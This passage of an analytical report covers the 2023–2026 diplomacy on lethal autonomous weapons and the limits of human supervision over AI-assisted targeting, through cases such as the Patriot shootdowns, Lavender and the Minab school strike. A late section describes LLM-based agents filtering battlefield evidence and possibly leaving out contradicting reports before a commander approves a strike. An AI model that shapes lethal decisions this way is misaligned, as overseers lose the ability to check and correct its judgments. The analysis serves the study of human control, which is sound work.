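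The United States put forward its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The final version, from November of that year, covers all military AI. Under it, states should keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems, train the people who use them, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A February draft included a sentence about keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but the final version omitted it. The declaration prohibits nothing and sets no minimum for human judgment over a strike.

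The declaration's backing is now uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's count of 58 supporters is two years old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to training and assistance "previously done" under the declaration, and to Washington's "changing approach to the world". That suggests the practical work has faded, even if no government has formally withdrawn. Because the declaration has no legal force, it depends heavily on the United States, which leads it, and the White House's priority in 2026 has been faster adoption of AI.

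Support has also fallen for REAIM, a parallel, Dutch-led series of summits on responsible military AI that sought to win over the biggest military powers. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the text from the 2024 summit in Seoul, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. SIPRI notes that the next summit was postponed and took place in February 2026. There, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, but not the United States or China, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*.

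### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote and none has a veto, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. It passed a second in December 2024, by 166 to 3. In both, the Assembly asked for reports and consultations. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show that the objectors are a small minority, too few to block a resolution when consensus is not required.

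The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the 2025 resolution, which called for three days of discussion among member states in 2026. The American delegation said this risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance of the technology.

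The United States presumably voted against the three days of discussion, which seem modest in themselves, because it worried about where they would lead. The history of the Geneva talks gives that worry some basis, since supporters of a treaty have used each agreed text to argue for the next step.

### Two tiers, and what goes in each

Most treaty proposals now have two tiers. The first prohibits some autonomous weapons completely, and the second allows the rest under restrictions. This avoids a problem with a simple ban, which would either cover missile defenses or leave most autonomous weapons without any new rule. It also lets governments agree on the two tiers while disagreeing about which weapons belong in each.

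The ICRC's first tier would include weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed a much smaller first tier, limited to weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. In 2023 the United States and six allies, including Britain and Japan, submitted draft articles whose prohibitions mostly restated the law of war.

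The CCW's expert group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair revised after each round of talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025. Its first tier prohibits using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, or weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Most of this was already law, but a separate rule on effects makes it harder for a commander to claim not to have known how a weapon would behave.

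The second tier contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft says that such judgment and control are "needed" for lawful use and that states "should" ensure them through measures including these:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- make sure the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
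- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without a person's involvement, including through machine learning during the mission
- make sure people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

This is more informative than the American standard of appropriate judgment because it gives commanders specific things to limit. The limit on the number of engagements is particularly useful, since a weapon that may strike 50 times in an hour is far more dangerous than one that may strike only once in that hour. Directive 3000.09 mentions time and area but does not specify other limits.

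The draft still leaves large gaps. Because it says "and/or", a timer can replace the ability to call off an attack. "Context-appropriate" sets no minimum, so two governments can interpret it as differently as they interpret "appropriate". The measures are also recommendations, since the draft says states "should" take them.

The proposals differ most clearly over two weapons. One is a munition that hunts for tanks in a defined area for an hour after losing contact with its operator. The other is a gun that selects human targets around a military base, and an operator can stop it.

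| Proposal | Tank-hunting munition | Gun that selects people |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Probably not allowed, because nobody can supervise it | Prohibited |
| Seven European states | Allowed under restrictions | Allowed under restrictions |
| United States and six allies | Allowed if its use is lawful | Allowed if its use is lawful |
| December 2025 draft | Allowed if it has a self-destruct or similar device and its effects are predictable | Not prohibited, but hard to fit with the limit to military objects |

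None of these texts works through the two cases, so the answers apply each text's general conditions to them.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group officially adopted its final report on 4 September, although delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September after the chair asked them to "stop the clock". The report contains a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that lawful use requires control and human judgment, and measures to reduce risks.

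The characterization had changed repeatedly. A provisional version from November 2024, which Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes, covered systems that can "identify and/or select" and engage a target. By December 2025 it covered only systems that can identify, select and engage a target, so a system that only selected among targets a person had already identified could fall outside it. The September text keeps all three functions and refers to results that involve "loss of life".

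In other ways the September text is broad. EJIL: Talk! points out that earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, whereas the adopted wording requires only that they operate together. In a network where any of several drones might spot a target and any of several launchers might fire, the autonomous weapon could consist of different parts each time. States might then have to legally review radars or software that they have never considered weapons. The chair said that the new wording made no substantial difference, but it could matter to a government that wants to protect its targeting software from scrutiny.

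According to the United Nations transcript, the chair also recorded an understanding that a system counts as autonomous if people choose only a class of target and the system decides which members of that class to attack. The US directive has made the same distinction since 2023, so the two definitions are now closer on the point where agreement matters most.

The rules on use became weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Earlier drafts had also referred to international law generally, which would have included human rights law, but the final text refers only to the law of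 war.

Removing "design and development" is probably the most serious of these changes. A rule that applies only to use binds commanders, who may have no way to add a recall function or a better sensor. The US directive covers design in detail, so the United States helped remove from the international text something it requires of its own military.

Austria and Turkey had both joined the consensus on the group's report, but they disagreed about what it should lead to. Austria told the September preparatory meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still called the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiations. Turkey said the group's work should not be the basis of a binding instrument or a step toward one.

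### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Liu (2025) had warned in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that states might not even begin negotiating by then.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor, 70 of which could take part in the convention's decisions because they were members. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots listed 98 states by the middle of the conference as supporting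 a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

Supporters of binding rules backed different timetables. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, describes an Irish-led proposal that 50 states backed on 22 October. Under it, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. A protocol, which is an additional treaty under the convention, binds only the states that accept it. Another proposal, which a clear majority backed early in the week, would have allowed until 2028.

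Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the talks. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the disruption to a dispute over observers' rights. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegations continued to meet informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

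The wording then became steadily weaker, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
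| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Delegates finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations.

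The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it seems. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that resolution specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument, which could be a treaty or a list of suggestions, and any single state can block either. The loss of "protocol" and of "prohibitions and restrictions" therefore weakened the mandate more than the change of verb did.

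Other states share the blame with Russia. Two EU diplomats told Politico, as Stanciuc reports, that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Both had backed the Irish-led call for a negotiating mandate a month earlier, so the total of 98 states overstated how firm some of them were.

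The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is fair compared with the previous mandate, which only allowed the group to formulate "elements" of an instrument. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome "an empty agreement", which is more accurate if the goal was to commit states to binding rules.

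### Why the objectors object

Russia's delegate in September gave two main reasons. The first was that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that Russia sees no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions or prohibitions. The second was that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could make their use less harmful under the law of war. The United States has made similar arguments in its papers on precision and on protecting civilians, and according to Jurist it favored voluntary norms at the conference.

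The first reason is correct but incomplete. A commander who sends a munition into a crowded market breaks the law regardless of who or what picks the target. But governments that agree on the existing law disagree about what it requires of a person who launches a munition and loses contact with it. A new rule would be meant to settle that disagreement. Austria told the same meeting that states needed legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and the table of national policies suggests that many different approaches already exist.

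The second reason is at least as good an argument for regulation as against it. If some autonomous weapons spare civilians, a two-tier treaty could permit those and restrict the others. It would be a good argument against a complete ban, but the main proposals in November did not seek one.

Turkey made a narrower point when it joined the September consensus, saying that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over every phase of a weapon's use. Few supporters of a treaty ask for that. The December draft would have accepted limits that people set in advance, so Turkey was guarding against a stricter reading than the text supported.

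Britain's public statement in September was much friendlier. It welcomed the report, asked for a new mandate that could command broad support, and praised the CCW as uniquely suited to the work. The CCW decides by consensus, so "broad support" has to include Russia, and this preference limits how strong any result can be. A British official could reply that a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain the weapons most likely to appear on a battlefield.

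That is the best argument for staying in the CCW. States that want binding rules could negotiate among themselves, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it made the mines less acceptable and reduced trade in them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian attack, and the same fear would affect any ban on autonomous weapons.

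Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that the debate wrongly treats a binding treaty as the only alternative to doing nothing. States could, for example, agree on common test standards or on how to record a weapon's targeting decisions while they argue about a treaty. This would be worth doing, but the September talks show that it would be difficult, since the objectors also removed references to reliability and traceability from a non-binding report.

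### The timetable to 2028

The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and will report back in 2028. According to Jurist, it will also recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The convention's members must then decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a protocol.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's observation that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Even if the group succeeded on schedule, a protocol would bind governments only after they ratified it, which often takes years. The Pentagon plans for its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating in 2027, before the group has finished its draft.

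## Can people supervise these weapons in practice?

Any rule on human control that the Geneva group drafts by 2028 will work only if the people allowed to stop a weapon can do so in practice. An operator with a working stop button may still not have time to check a target, or may have no good reason to doubt the machine.

### How many targets can one person check?

Suppose a system proposes *n* engagements a minute and an operator needs *t* seconds to check each one. The operator can check 60/*t* of them a minute. If *n* is larger than that, the remaining *n* − 60/*t* go unchecked. With six proposals a minute, the numbers are:

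| Seconds per check | Checked per minute | Unchecked per minute | Operators needed to check all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 30 |

An operator who takes 20 seconds to check each target can check 30 in ten minutes. If the weapon finds 60 targets in that time, 30 are left unchecked, and what happens to them depends on the weapon's default. If the weapon waits for approval, it leaves those 30 alone for now, and the operator would need another ten minutes to check them. If it fires unless somebody objects, it may already have attacked 30 targets that nobody checked.

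The table understates the difficulty of supervision because it is based on an operator who never rests and targets that arrive at even intervals. Real attacks come in bursts. An operator who needs ten seconds for each check can keep up with a steady six missiles a minute, but if all six appear together and land within 30 seconds, the operator has time to check only three.

Time to review each target can also be short in planned strikes, although it is measured over hours rather than seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for targeting. With 20 people, the corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. According to The Decoder, Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the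 first day of the 2026 war against Iran. If 2,000 people each spent 12 hours reviewing that many targets, each target would get 24 person-hours of attention, compared with about 14 minutes if 20 people did the work.

This is only an illustration. The military has not published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, and planners had been preparing some of them for years. Much of the work that software replaces is tedious and involves little judgment. But a person might have noticed a mistake during some of the hours it saves.

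### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people, even though they did not have too many targets to check. In 30 days, only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas the crews were defending, and the crews engaged all nine.

A Patriot battery has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls that the Army at first told units not to use this mode. The Army reversed that guidance after Patriots engaged Iraqi Scud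 missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query asking whether the aircraft was friendly and got no answer, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without any warning to the pilot or navigator. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

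The crew had followed the rules for self-defense, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what other aircraft were in the air.

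Commanders then tried to give people a chance to check the system's targets. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, two batteries and a command center all mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. According to the official summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". A Patriot missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

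Accounts differ on whether anybody decided to fire. The Post reported that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as saying that the center ordered a battery "to launch status". In Hawley's account, the officer in charge only wanted the launchers ready, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying the launchers fired them. Hawley also says that radar interference created the original, false track, and that the interceptor found the jet while searching for a missile that did not exist. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because it depended on one person remembering a setting under pressure.

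The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found several causes of the Patriot friendly fire. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries were badly connected to other air defenses. Crews operated the Patriot in a "largely automatic" way, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky with many friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else had "atrophied".

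The board's figures also help explain why trusting the machine seemed reasonable. Patriots shot down roughly one allied aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, out of about 41,000 flown. But there were so few enemy missiles that, by Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew that believed every alarm would have been right the other nine times. An operator could go through most of the war without seeing a false alarm and then have a minute to recognize one.

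Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He still favors automation against a mass missile attack, when operators who insisted on checking everything would be overwhelmed. The Patriot accidents are therefore a better argument against leaving a weapon in automatic mode during quiet periods than against having the mode at all.

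### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's bad advice, or to miss something because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

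*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both errors on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People were told different things about how much testing or training the adviser had been through.

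People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how much people relied on the algorithm. A short military course could therefore move a recruit from healthy suspicion to overconfidence.

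Horowitz and Kahn had argued that members of the public were a fair substitute for the junior personnel who would do this work. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, and the researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and, overall, trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

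This is encouraging, but the comparison has weaknesses. The public took the survey at least two years before the cadets did, and attitudes to AI changed a lot in between, which may explain some of the difference. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit for a survey that took about 12 minutes. None of them was tired or frightened, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the result.

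Better software may not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a machine has been right 199 times in a row, an operator has good reason to expect it to be right again, so checking the 200th target carefully feels like a waste of effort. This leaves the operator badly prepared for the rare errors that supervision is meant to catch.

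### Guidance and target selection in Ukraine

Attack drones have more autonomy in the war in Ukraine than in any earlier war, but most of the well-documented autonomy is terminal guidance. After an operator marks a vehicle on the screen, software steers the drone for the last stretch, often a few hundred meters, even if jamming cuts the link. Under the US definition, these drones are semi-autonomous.

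Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for one hit would fall from nearly seven to fewer than two. The hit rates come from a war rather than a controlled trial, and they don't measure whether operators chose the right targets.

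With terminal guidance, the operator still makes a real decision to attack, but may then be unable to call the drone off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target truck, or if the software loses the truck behind trees and locks on to another. However, this unsupervised period lasts only seconds.

There is much less evidence about drones that choose targets themselves. The description of Russia's V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source. There is no public data comparing how often such drones and human pilots attack the wrong target. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that guidance helps against jamming, but very weak evidence that machines can safely choose what to attack.

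### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Ukraine also uses software such as Delta and Kropyva, which combines battlefield data and recommends what to do. Software that only recommends targets does not fire anything, so the US directive does not require senior review for it, no matter how many people die in the resulting strikes.

The best-known example is Lavender, software that Israel has used in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, covers both this report and the Israeli army's response. The Israeli army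 acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources and does not replace the analysts. It called the reported figures "baseless in fact".

Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds was probably incorrect. They cite later Washington Post reporting and suggest that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept.

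If the original figures were right, reviewing all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours, and some 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 37,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 18 people. An army could have had enough people for that more careful review, though perhaps not at the speed it wanted.

The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer is only partly reassuring. When a commander accepts a certain level of confidence, a human has decided how many mistakes to tolerate but has not judged any particular person on the list. Analysts may then have made a real judgment about each person, but Israel has not published the records that would settle this. Lavender's existence and its use in targeting are well established, but the length of the reviews and the error rate are not.

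### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during morning classes. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the death toll at at least 175. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

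The strike on the Minab school appears to have relied on outdated intelligence. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which shows that the building stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website and was active on social media. The Decoder, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, writes that an American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems did not share data. According to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), officials had also ignored repeated, more general warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency".

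AI's role in the school strike is harder to establish. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said Maven helped to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and to choose weapons, but this does not show whether Maven contributed to this particular strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed.

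Later reports described a larger role for AI. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than these findings, which list AI as one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said that Central Command had held an initial version of the report since April.

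The accounts conflict less than they seem to. People let the records go out of date, and if Maven recommended the site, it passed on their mistake faster than human analysts would have. Militaries made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because targeting databases still listed it at its old address. A slower process in 2026 might have caught the error, but only if somebody had ordered a new image or found the 2019 note.

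The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It also concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and did not hit it by accident during an attack on the base (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). This fits with old intelligence that still labeled the building as military, but it does not settle whether anyone knew it was a school.

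None of this would have broken the Pentagon's rules on autonomy, because a Tomahawk that flies to a location people have chosen does not select its own target, and Maven is not a weapon. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer still saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In September, witnesses at a hearing in Washington similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). An approver who saw only an old label and an old picture would have had little reason to object, even with an hour to think about it.

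### When AI agents interpret the evidence

The approver's problem could get worse if AI agents decide what the evidence means. Davidovic's argument about agents built on large language models runs roughly as follows:

1. Data about a battlefield arrive from many sensors and reports, and they often conflict. A drone may show four vehicles where a patrol reported "a small convoy".
2. An agent decides which sources to trust, what the disagreement means and whether to send another sensor to look. It also decides when it is confident enough to stop, and whether to ask a person.
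3. The commander sees the resulting picture and a recommendation, and decides whether to attack.
4. International proposals ask for human judgment when someone deploys or uses a weapon. By then, the agent has made many of the judgments on which the decision depends.
5. The person's approval therefore has too little effect to count as the judgment and control that those proposals require.

Older software also combines data, but engineers have to tell it in advance what to look for. During an operation, a commander could tell an agent in plain language that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks, and the agent would work out how to search. This flexibility is useful, but it also means nobody can list the agent's choices beforehand.

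Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future, but considers a ban unrealistic. These agents may not be in service yet. Davidovic uses Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, as a model of the task, but notes that there is no public evidence that such an agent runs it. But militaries want them. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

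The fourth step is the most persuasive. A commander who carefully reads an agent's entire summary may not know that it left out the one report that contradicted its conclusion. This failure is harder to recognize than that of an operator who approves every target on a screen without reading the details.

The fifth step is less certain, because it depends on what the agent replaces. In Minab, the human system lost the important note, and an agent that searched every database might have found it. Commanders could also require agents to show contradictory evidence and keep the original data available. Davidovic's argument is conceptual, so experiments are needed to find out whether people would look at that data. A useful test would plant a decisive contradiction in the raw data and measure how often officers find it with and without an agent's summary.

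### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training is the usual recommendation for improving supervision. The West Point results are consistent with training being effective, but the Patriot's history is discouraging. After 2003, the Army taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and still moved people on before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Simulators are of limited help because it is hard to rehearse a situation nobody has imagined. Training probably improves supervision, but there is no good evidence that a short course is enough.

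Better screens and controls should help too. The directive already requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and the F/A-18 accident shows why, if Hawley's account is correct. A display that warned "making this launcher ready will fire it" might have saved the pilot. The Defense Science Board recommended changes to the Patriot's software and displays to give operators more control, but its public summary could not cover whether they worked. In Minab, the software reportedly already included alerts about old intelligence, but officials apparently ignored them. A system that held back each target until somebody confirmed it with a recent image would be harder to ignore, although a hurried officer could still confirm the target without looking at the image.

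The Cove article suggests several procedures for units that use AI in targeting, including a second person to approve riskier strikes and five questions for a legal officer. It offers them as examples to try, without evidence that they work. In the article's scenario, the commander has 90 seconds to authorize a strike and the lawyer has 30 seconds to advise, which leaves six seconds per question. A second approver also helps only if they have independent information. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command center agreed, which made the mistake more convincing.

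The evidence for slowing down is more direct, at least in one case, because the British inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles, so the war didn't show how much the delay would have weakened missile defense. Hawley thought the restriction had in effect taken the Patriot out of the fight. Delay does much less harm in attacks on buildings. The school had been in the same place for years, and the American military could have checked it at any time before the war.

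Limits on area, time and type of target reduce the number of hard decisions that reach the operator. The British inquiry said the Patriot's criteria should match the missiles Iraq was known to have, and noted that the Tornado might have taken another route if planners had considered where the batteries could fire. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. These are sensible inferences from accidents, but nobody has tested whether the changes would have prevented them. Limits also don't depend on anyone staying alert. They would have done little for Minab, where the target was a fixed building and the information about it was wrong.

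Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). No results are public. Software that compares new satellite images with old ones could plausibly have spotted the wall and the separate entrance. It would help much less if it used the same outdated records as the system it was checking, or if officers relied on its approval instead of looking for themselves.

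## Can the demand for more autonomy be reconciled with the demand for supervision?

Training, clearer screens and slower procedures can all help a person supervise a weapon, but none of them helps if the person cannot reach it. Governments nevertheless ask for more autonomy and for human supervision, sometimes in the same document. The Senate committee's draft defense bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and also requires appropriate human judgment. Four premises capture the apparent conflict:

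1. Militaries should field more autonomous weapons.
2. People must supervise lethal force.
3. A weapon is more autonomous the less it needs people to select and engage targets.
4. Supervising lethal force means being able to decide on or stop each engagement.

These premises do not yet contradict one another. Premise 3 is about what the weapon needs, and premise 4 is about what a person can do. An automatic gun on a warship needs nobody to approve its shots, but if the crew has time to switch it off, a navy could buy a hundred such guns and satisfy all four premises. A contradiction appears only with a fifth premise, which is a claim about how militaries plan to fight:

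5. Militaries want many of these weapons for missions in which jamming, speed or numbers would keep anyone from deciding on or stopping each engagement.

Premises 1, 3 and 5 together imply that militaries should field some weapons that will attack when nobody can intervene, but premises 2 and 4 imply that they must not use those weapons to kill. To avoid this contradiction, one has to reject or narrow a premise.

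| Position | Premise | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the mission beforehand | 4 | A decision about the whole mission counts as supervision |
| Allow autonomy only against objects or in defense | 1 | Militaries should field more autonomous weapons only for those uses |
| Automate everything except target selection | 3 | Flying, searching and homing count as autonomy too |
| Vary supervision with the situation | 4 | Only some situations require control over each engagement |
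| Treat autonomy and control as separate scales | 5 | Good design can keep people in control of highly automated weapons |
| Let better machines act alone | 2 | People need not supervise a machine that does better without them |
| Ban weapons that act alone | 1 | Militaries should not field weapons that nobody can stop |

The first five positions try to keep both demands in some form, while the last two give one of them up.

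### Judging the mission instead of each strike

Hepworth and colleagues make the fullest case for moving human judgment earlier. They find it "paradoxical" to pursue autonomous systems and then limit them so that people can keep control. A weapon that depends on a constant radio link also gives the enemy an obvious target. Under their idea of human command, the machine would continue the mission if the link failed. In their view, this leaves no gap in responsibility because a chain of human decisions always leads up to the launch.

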